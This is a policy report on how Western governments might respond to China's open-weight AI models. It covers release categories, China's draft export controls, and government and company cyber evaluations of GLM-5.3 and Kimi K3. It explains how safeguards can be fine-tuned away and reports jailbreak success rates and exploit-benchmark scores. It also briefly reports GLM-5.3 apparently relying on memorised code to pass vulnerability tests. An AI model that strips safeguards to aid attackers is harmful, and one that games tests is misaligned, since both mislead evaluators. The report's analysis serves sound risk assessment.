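# Western policy if China's most capable AI models stay open, and if they close

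## Open weights, Chinese models and the decision facing Western governments

Anyone can download and run an open-weight AI model. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers run by the developer or a partner, and customers send requests to them. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Developers in many countries, including the United States, build products on these Chinese models, which trail the best closed American systems by months. Western governments have to decide how to respond without knowing whether the Chinese releases will continue.

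### What a developer gives away with the weights

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights using a vast quantity of text and other examples until the model's outputs become useful. *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 report on open weights by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), describes the weights as encoding what the model has learned. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts. Once a model has been trained, copying its weights costs almost nothing.

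People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates their openness. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, so an outsider can use the model but can't rebuild it from scratch. Some also attach licence conditions. The distinction matters less for assessing danger because, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, the weights are the part a person needs to repurpose a model.

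Closed models also vary in how much access users get. Some developers offer only a chat window. Others let programmers connect their own software to the model, and a few let customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. In every case the developer runs the model and can log requests, refuse some of them, suspend an account or withdraw the model.

None of that applies to someone who has downloaded the weights. They can fine-tune the model on any data, merge it with another model, or store its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. NTIA notes that such changes usually take far less skill, money and computing power than training a new model. Someone with the weights can also run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they do with it. This is useful both to a hospital that must keep patient records on site and to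 a criminal, and the developer can't tell which of them downloaded the file.

The same freedom lets users remove safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon. Users of closed models sometimes get around these refusals through prompting, but the company can detect the method and patch the model for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, a person can train the refusals away and then share the altered copy with people who could not have made it themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens safeguards by accident. Researchers are working on models that resist tampering, and OpenAI used some of their methods in its open-weight releases, but it is still uncertain how well these methods withstand a determined attacker.

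Downloading a model is easier than running it, though. The largest models need a great deal of computing power and people who know how to use it, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier open weights (those of the most capable models) to come mostly from well-resourced groups. NTIA adds that very large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, and legal orders are easier to enforce against a data centre than against someone with a laptop.

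### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer can publish a closed model at any time, but it can't reliably withdraw a model it has published. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has the file can share it by other routes. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls distribution. If the developer finds a flaw after release, it can publish a repaired version, but people running the old one may never install it.

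Licences do little to control how open-weight models are used. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people in China put Meta's open-weight models to military use although Meta's terms forbade it. The worry that release cannot be reversed extends beyond American officials. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the safety group Concordia AI and for Z.ai, one of the main Chinese developers of open-weight models, treat this irreversibility as a defining feature of the risk.

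A restriction on publishing works best on models that haven't been published yet. But most research on what open-weight models can do uses models that are already out, so the evidence to justify restricting a model may arrive only after its release. NTIA made both points in 2024, and its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights but to monitor the field closely and build the capacity to act. The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so that advice may not hold now.

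### Distillation

Developers can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, through a method called distillation. They collect a strong model's answers to a large number of questions, then train a weaker model to imitate them. The strong model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. An account with the company that sells access to the teacher may be enough, unless that company notices and cuts it off.

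In distillation, the student model picks up only some of the teacher's abilities. How much it gains depends on what its developer asked the teacher and how capable the student already was. Distillation could still transfer some abilities from a closed American model to an open-weight Chinese one, which matters for any policy that assumes closed models stay contained. Developers can also distill open models, and no company can then limit how many questions they ask.

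### The companies and the agencies

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, publishes its Qwen models in many sizes. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, concentrates on large models. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes GLM. MiniMax, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi also publish weights.

The leading American models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed. Meta (Llama), Nvidia (Nemotron) and Google (Gemma) also release open-weight models, and in August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Europe's best-known open-weight developer is Mistral AI.

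Three government bodies matter throughout this report. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls, the rules that require companies to obtain a licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs the Chinese equivalent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests AI models, including Chinese ones. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time and about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That comparison suggests a lag of six months, where lag means the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. CAISI also works with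 Britain's AI Security Institute. In July 2026 they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a Moonshot model whose weights were due out that month.

### How Chinese weights came to matter

China's developers began this period behind. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training language models, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), many Chinese laboratories at first built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

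In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to work through problems step by step. It matched OpenAI's o1 on several standard tests, and anyone could download it. The release alarmed investors, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost more market value in one day than any other company in US stock market history. Specialists had been following DeepSeek for some time, but few other people in Washington or on Wall Street had.

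Other Chinese companies then published much more. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing open models, counted no releases from Baidu in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent each increased theirs eight- or ninefold. Users followed. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models and found that total downloads of Chinese ones overtook American ones in late July 2025. The best Chinese open model had already passed the best American open model in December 2024, on a ranking in which people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. (Closed American models were, and are, ahead of both.)

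The lead has since grown. eWeek reported in *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) that Hugging Face recorded about 2 billion downloads of Qwen models in the first seven months of 2026, against 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's. Chinese models also lead in South Korea, a US ally with a strong technology industry of its own. Korean developers published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* that 49.3% of them were built on Chinese models, 35.9% on American ones and 14.9% on Korean ones.

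Download counts are an imprecise measure of use, because automated software fetches the same file repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of staff. Lambert and Brand also found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, small by current standards, made up about three-quarters of the downloads they tracked. The counts are therefore decent evidence of whose technology the world is building on, but poor evidence of danger, which depends far more on the few largest models and what they can do.

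### The question for policy

Suppose the United States forbids its companies to publish the weights of any model with a certain dangerous capability. If a Chinese developer has already published a model with that capability, the ban doesn't stop people who mean harm from getting it, since they can download the Chinese model. If a Chinese developer publishes an equivalent four months later, the ban delays their access by four months. That delay may be worthwhile if defenders use it, but the ban burdens American developers and their users for as long as it lasts.

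If no Chinese equivalent appears, the same ban might keep the capability out of general circulation for much longer. This is uncertain because other countries also have developers, thieves can steal weights, and distillation can transfer part of a closed model's ability to an open one. Chinese models already published would also remain available, so a change of course in China would affect only future models. How much a US limit prevents therefore depends heavily on what Chinese companies and officials decide.

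Those decisions could go two ways:

- **The open scenario:** Chinese developers keep publishing the weights of their most capable models.
- **The closed scenario:** they withhold those weights, by choice or by government order, though they may still publish weaker models.

Late 2026 looks more like the first case, in which China's most capable models stay open. In November Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. An article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily on the spread of Chinese open models, *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), describes it as the largest open model in the world. This openness may not last. Stanford HAI found that government support had played a substantial part in the rise of Chinese open models and was not guaranteed to continue, and that the companies' ways of making money from them were unproven. Some recent large releases have also come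 with tighter licence terms.

A government that has to act anyway faces a series of questions, and the answers to the early ones shape the later ones:

1. What do Chinese developers release, and what do they already hold back?
2. How much danger does an open Chinese model add to what people can already do with existing models and tools?
3. Should the United States require a licence before American weights go abroad?
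4. At what level of capability should a law or a company's own policy stop publication at home, when comparable foreign weights are already public?
5. Should Western governments restrict the use of Chinese models in their own countries?
6. Should the United States and its allies supply more open models themselves, and who would pay for them?
7. Which defences need to be ready before more capable weights spread?
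8. If China's most capable models close, does the case for US limits on publishing become stronger?
9. Are there limits that China would accept as well?
10. Which of these policies are worth adopting now, before anyone knows which scenario will come about?

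## Establishing what China releases and what it withholds

Most of the strongest models that Chinese developers have launched are available for download as of early December 2026, so China is in the open scenario for now. But developers use "open" to mean several different things. Stanford HAI describes openness as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that anyone can download under some licence. Policy analysts need coarser categories. They can sort any Chinese flagship (a developer's most capable model) by whether its weights are public, how long after launch they were released, and what the licence requires of companies that earn money from the model.

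### Five kinds of release

| Kind of release | How to recognise it | Open for misuse risk? | Open for commercial competition? | Cases from 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full and prompt | The flagship's weights are public soon after launch, free for any use | Yes | Yes | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Delayed for testing | The developer holds the weights back for an assessment, then publishes them | No during the delay, yes afterwards | Yes, but later | GLM-5.3 |
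| Public with charges | Anyone can download the weights, but large commercial users owe money | Yes | Partly | Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 |
| Weaker models only | The flagship stays on the company's servers while lesser models are public | Only up to the level of the public models | Largely, wherever a lesser model is good enough | Qwen 3.6, ByteDance, Baidu |
| None | The developer publishes no weights | No, leaving aside theft and distillation | Only as a paid service | No major Chinese developer |

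The two "open" columns differ most for models with licence fees. A criminal who downloads the weights won't pay the fee, and the developer has no way of knowing that they owe it, so the model is as open to misuse as a free one. The fee does matter to a cloud company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it, because the company is visible, has assets and can be sued. The company has to build the fee into its prices, which weakens the competition that open weights would otherwise create.

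When a developer releases only its weaker models, keeping the flagship closed limits what a malicious user can obtain. It affects ordinary commerce much less, since small models make up about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

A release can belong to two of these kinds at once, as when a developer delays the weights and then charges for their use. The analyst should record both, because the delay matters to people who defend computer networks and the charge matters to people who buy or sell AI services.

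Whether China as a whole counts as open depends on the policy concern. The risk of misuse depends on the most capable Chinese model with public weights, whichever company made it. ByteDance keeps its best models closed, but that does not protect anyone from a person who misuses a model downloaded from Moonshot. Commercial competition also depends on the number of companies, because customers get better prices when several suppliers offer comparable models.

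### The releases of 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) that Moonshot also released a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure. K3 ranked third in overall intelligence on tests by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

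Moonshot uploaded K3 promptly, eleven days after launch, but the model isn't free for every use. According to Xinhua, the company's statement permits developers to run and adapt K3 for internal research or for products they sell to end users. That permission doesn't cover companies that host the model for others. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot wants a share of the revenue from these companies. K3 therefore counts as a public model with charges for some uses.

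Alibaba changed course twice. It had already kept one flagship, Qwen 3 Max, closed while publishing most of the Qwen family. Earlier in 2026 it offered the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only through its API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests to a model on Alibaba's servers. Within a year it went back to publishing the weights of its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8, whose flagship has 2.4 trillion parameters, and it copied Moonshot by asking outside hosts for a share of their revenue.

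DeepSeek's terms are the most generous. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, Rong (2026) notes that DeepSeek put the complete weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Hugging Face under the MIT licence. That licence lets anyone use, change or sell the model without paying.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for a security assessment. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that they were available by 22 October. When judging the risk of misuse, an analyst should have treated the model as closed during the assessment and should treat it as open now. The assessment may have led Z.ai to change the model before release, but it doesn't make the released weights any less open.

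ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed and Baidu keeps ERNIE 5.0 closed, but both publish many other models. Baidu put roughly a hundred releases on Hugging Face in 2025 and would look like one of the most open developers in China if judged only by that number. Both companies belong in the "weaker models only" row.

Moonshot's November release of Kimi K3.1 Pro kept the Chinese frontier open. On the evidence of 2026, China counts as open in assessing misuse risk. It also counts as open in assessing commercial competition, but with a growing number of charges, and two of its largest technology companies withhold their best models.

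### What the state had done by the summer

The Chinese government could stop these releases. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, infers from this that officials found the risks of publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 tolerable. That is reasonable for those models, but it doesn't show which risks officials would consider too great, or whether they have decided.

Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July does not settle the question either. The first of its four points included a call to encourage open source, but the second was about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable, and the speech closed with a demand for better measures against loss of control. Some foreign readers nonetheless took the call as a commitment by China to open weights whatever the risk. Webster also traces the phrase about open source to a 2017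 national AI plan, written before today's language models existed, where it referred to sharing technology more broadly. The speech is good evidence that the leadership approves of openness in general, but weak evidence about any particular model.

Officials were discussing limits at about the same time. In July Reuters reported that the authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites that report, and Cheung and Wang add that the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) convened the companies. At the meetings officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* dates the talks from June and found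 no related decision or published regulation.

Leaders of Chinese laboratories at the Shanghai conference, however, reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Both accounts can be true, since a ministry can ask companies about possible limits without pressing them to adopt any. Executives talking to foreign visitors also have a reason to play down the chance that their models will become unavailable.

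The most detailed proposal came from an academic. In May the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source technology, where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

- **Basic and general-purpose technology:** developers would file a notice with the regulator and could then publish.
- **Strategic and frontier technology:** developers would face real export controls and have to pass a security assessment.
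- **Core technology that bears on national security:** developers would generally not publish it, or would do so only within a tightly controlled circle.

Huang Li, another scholar, whose research has state funding, similarly wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons. Cheung and Wang think the government is converging on a tiered system, partly because Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the idea to the public by late July. They concede that no legislation contains such a system.

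### MOFCOM's October draft

On 16 October, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Their notice, Announcement No. 48 (2026), invited comments until 15 November. It also required companies to register exports of the listed technologies from the day of publication until a revised catalogue takes effect. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the thresholds below are still proposals, but the registration requirement is already in force.

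The draft is tiered, though its tiers aren't Chen's. It would ban the export of large models that developers trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and restrict those trained on the less sensitive "important data", whatever the model's size. Other large-model technology would fall under the restrictions if it met any one of three tests, which Yuyuan Tantian also set out in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post explaining the "Chinese AI ban":

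- training took at least 10^26 calculations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The catalogue would also cover some uses of AI in hacking. Companies could not export technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and they would need a licence to export technology that helps find software vulnerabilities.

In answers to reporters (2026), MOFCOM's spokesperson explained how this would apply to open models. The controls would not cover technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. A company that wants to publish restricted technology for the first time would need a licence, but the ministry would grant it automatically, almost as soon as the company applied. Customers abroad could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and APIs without a licence.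 But if a Chinese company installed a restricted model on a foreign customer's own machines, that would count as an export.

Rong finds that Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft export controls would not restrict the Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek models, because their weights are already public. Among these four flagships, the draft would mainly constrain the developer of ERNIE 5.0, which had published nothing of its best model.

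This is much less strict than Chen's scheme, which would require a frontier model to pass a security assessment before publication. As drafted, the automatic licence is close to a formality, though it gives the ministry notice of a release and perhaps a convenient point at which to intervene. MOFCOM's answers don't make clear whether a general-purpose model that can write malicious code would count as banned technology. If it did, the automatic licence might not help, because companies can obtain licences only for restricted technologies.

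The interim registration requirement has not stopped releases. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then published models and licensed them abroad. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out while the requirement was in force.

### How analysts get the classification wrong

Alibaba, China's largest publisher of open models, withheld its best model, Qwen 3.6. Webster thinks the reason was more likely commercial than government pressure. Alibaba runs a huge cloud business, so it can serve many users itself, and customers who come for the model may buy other services. Start-ups short of chips have less to gain from keeping a model to themselves. Chinese media had also described a dispute inside Alibaba in January, in which engineers wanted to publish everything and managers cared more about API revenue. Alibaba then published Qwen 3.8. If withholding Qwen 3.6 had been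 the start of a state-ordered closure, the state would have had to change its mind within months.

If one company withholds a model, that should therefore count as the company's own decision unless there is better evidence that the government ordered it. A published order would settle the matter, as would a developer's statement that officials had told it to stop releasing models openly. If several companies with different businesses closed their flagship models at about the same time, that would be strong evidence of a government order, though not proof.

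Chinese policy favours open source, but companies decide whether to release their models. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, writes that China has opted to go "all in" on open source, which makes these separate decisions sound like a national one. Z.ai kept its flagship closed in 2024 and changed its mind after seeing how much attention DeepSeek's R1 attracted. Li Zixuan, a product director there, gave another commercial reason, saying that American customers won't accept an API from a Chinese company, so the company has to publish the model to reach them. If Z.ai found a better way to win those customers, it could close its models again without any change in Chinese policy.

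A model can also be misclassified when its developer announces it before publishing the weights. Kimi K3 was closed for eleven days in July, although its developer had promised to publish it. Alibaba also previewed Qwen 3.8 and said the weights would follow. Such promises should be noted, but the classification should change on the day people can download the weights. Each version of each model should be classified separately, since the Qwen name has covered both open and closed models in the same year.

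Coverage of the October draft shows how easily a procedure can be mistaken for a ruling. Rong's headline called the draft a "Chinese AI ban", and Yuyuan Tantian wrote its post to rebut that reading. English-language coverage then made the opposite mistake. ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a translation in which the two companies "obtained" the rights to open-source and license their models. According to the Chinese post, they completed a registration, then published and licensed the models. Announcement No. 48 requires companies to register and doesn't mention approval, so the episode isn't evidence that officials examined either company's models and judged them safe to publish. The only source for the registrations is an account tied to the state broadcaster, and neither company had replied to Reuters' questions about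 them.

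## Measuring what an open Chinese model adds to the danger

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. A very capable model adds little if an equally capable one is already public, but a model well behind the frontier can add a lot if it is the first model anyone can download that has a particular dangerous ability.

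Webster asks whether any attackers have the skill, computing power and motive to attack China, and lack only a better open model. His answer is "maybe and maybe not". The question applies equally to attacks on Western targets.

### The choices behind a measurement

An analyst has to start with a particular harm, because a model can be good at hacking and useless for other dangerous work. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about anything else. A hacker has to find a flaw in software, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and often work through a network one machine at a time. A model can improve at one of these jobs without improving at the others.

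The analyst then needs a baseline. Existing open-weight models are the most direct one, since anyone who downloads the new model could have downloaded those instead. Closed models are often more capable, but attackers have to get past their safeguards and may lose their accounts, so these models count only to the extent that criminals can misuse them. The baseline should also include human skill and ordinary software tools. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos models were finding. A skilled team therefore gains less from such a model than the list of flaws suggests, while an amateur may gain more. The baseline also rises with every release, which is a problem for companies that base their release thresholds on what foreign rivals have published.

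Comparing a model with a human expert on a single task can miss some of the danger the model adds. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal hacking economy. He thinks a privately run model could transform that economy by helping with many tasks in turn, so that criminals can manage teams of hacking agents.

Testers should also weaken or remove a model's safeguards before they measure what it can do, because attackers will do the same. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, they measured the American models' maximum ability by switching off their outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. A closed model can therefore score higher in such a comparison and still be less useful to a criminal than the open one.

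Finally, running the model takes a lot of hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone take up about 750 gigabytes, far more than a single graphics card can hold. Webster says the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity.

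But attackers don't have to buy that hardware. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with two of Anthropic's models. Those prices are for using someone else's servers, and the owner can refuse a customer. Japan's AI Safety Institute cites reports that some attackers instead run open-weight models on cloud systems they have hijacked, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report on the institute's tests. The need for hardware therefore limits individuals with a home computer and very large operations, but it does much less to stop an organised group that needs a server for a few days.

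### GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it was delaying the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had built this ability by training the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments. It also reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Several outside groups then ran their own tests.

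In its assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to write an exploit for each flaw, and grading software runs it to see what it achieves. Each task earns up to 16 points, with full marks for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose. GLM-5.3 averaged about 9.8 points. CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, so the figure is higher than a single attempt would normally give.

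Japan's AI Safety Institute ran the same test with one attempt per task and published its results on 30 October. GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points, compared with 3.37 for its predecessor GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8, a closed Anthropic model. GLM-5.3 reached the most serious category of exploit on eight of the 41 tasks, achieving arbitrary code execution on seven of them. GLM-5.2 never reached that category, and Opus 4.8 did so once. 日本時事新聞 reports an estimated cost of $679 for all 41 tasks, or about $17 each.

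The institute nearly reported the opposite, because in its first run GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points, well below GLM-5.2. Staff then read the logs and found that the model had submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings in the software connecting the model to the test, mostly affecting whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. A low score on a dangerous capability can therefore come from a badly configured test, and attackers can keep adjusting their own setup until the model works.

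ExploitBench could also overstate the danger. The grading software runs V8 on its own, without the other protections of a real browser, so a successful exploit in the test would not by itself let an attacker take over someone's computer. All the flaws in the test are already known, and GLM-5.3 may have seen analyses of them or working exploits during training, so the test doesn't show whether the model can find new flaws. Exploits for known flaws are still useful to criminals, because many organisations are slow to install patches.

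Anthropic published its own analysis on 29 September, in which Fasano and colleagues likened GLM-5.3 to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits entirely by itself, and had offered it only to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarised the result as a near match. In Anthropic's simulated tests, attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased the abilities available to malicious users, though they added that defenders could use the model too.

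Anthropic competes with Z.ai by selling access to closed models, so it stands to gain if customers or officials decide that a cheaper open rival is unsafe. Results from CAISI and Japan support Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 is good at writing exploits. Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview deserves more caution, because the company was judging a rival's product against its own. The safeguard figures matter mainly for people who lack the skill or patience to remove the safeguards from the downloaded weights.

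Irregular, a company that assesses AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 on whole attacks in 13 simulated scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from mistakes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model never refused and completed three scenarios at least once. In those three, it moved between machines on the simulated network and wrote its own tools to extract the target data. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Completing a scenario at least once doesn't show how often the model fails, which matters to an attacker who may get only one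 chance before defenders notice.

Irregular separately tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. In some of those runs the memorised code only confirmed what the model had already found, but in others it provided an early clue. Scores on tests of this kind may therefore overstate how well a model would do on code it has never seen. Pogorelec notes that Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models.

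The tests are good evidence that GLM-5.3 added to the capabilities anyone could already download. It is much better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits, and two government bodies independently measured high scores. None of the tests involved a well-defended real network, so the results don't show how many additional successful attacks to expect.

### How Kimi K3 compared

In July, only weeks before GLM-5.3 appeared, UK AISI and CAISI published a more reassuring assessment of Kimi K3. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

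Their other test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so UK AISI and CAISI inferred that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, the two institutes could also run only some of their usual tests, and they based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

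GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 points in Japan, or 52% of the maximum, well above K3's 32%. Different laboratories produced these figures, but both also tested GLM-5.2 and got fairly similar results, 24% in the joint assessment and 21% in Japan. The 20-percentage-point gap between K3 and GLM-5.3 is much larger than that 3-point difference, so it probably reflects the models more than the laboratories.

GLM-5.3 has about a quarter as many parameters as K3. It has the same design as GLM-5.2 but differs in its later training. Officials would not have foreseen the jump in hacking ability from a model's size or general ranking. They would have needed to test each new release specifically for hacking.

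### Why estimates of the lag differ

Officials can use the lag to estimate roughly how long they have before a capability spreads. Webster says the consensus in Silicon Valley is roughly six months. Published estimates range from about two to ten months.

Several of them concern general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index from Artificial Analysis, and the research group Epoch AI used its own index. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, a group that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a person.

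Other estimates cover only hacking. UK AISI based its estimate on its own tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published for Epoch AI in October, gives another. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports one from Lyptus Research, which measured the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete.

| Source | What it measures | Estimated lag |
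| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| UK AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
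| The Decoder | Length of hacking task completed | About 5.7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Both of Raschka's figures are for the same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out. By 3 December another 29 days had passed without a better open model, bringing the lag to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, and then it drops, so an estimate made just after a big release will look short.

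Epoch AI's estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones differ by two or three months depending on whether it measures general ability or hacking. Part of the reason may be that closed models suddenly improved at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. An open model that scores just below a closed model that made such a jump is matched with the previous closed model instead, so a few points on a test can change the estimated lag by months.

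Even within hacking, the measured gap depends on the type of test. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short, separate tasks but almost seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model has to keep a plan going for much longer. AISI gives the longer figure less weight because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

*How far behind are open models?* found a much longer lag on tests whose questions are private. It attributes this to developers of open models training towards the public tests or failing to remove the answers from their training data. However, to keep private questions secret, testers often use open models hosted by outside companies, which sometimes run them badly. That would make the lag look longer than it is.

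Findings about the trend also differ, but they are compatible because they concern different abilities. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap in general ability had been growing since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against tracking all models over time on a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era.

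The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Raschka counts from the day the public could use a closed model, and he notes that companies may have reached the same score earlier in private. The choice of date can change the lag considerably for a model like Mythos Preview, which only selected defenders could use at first.

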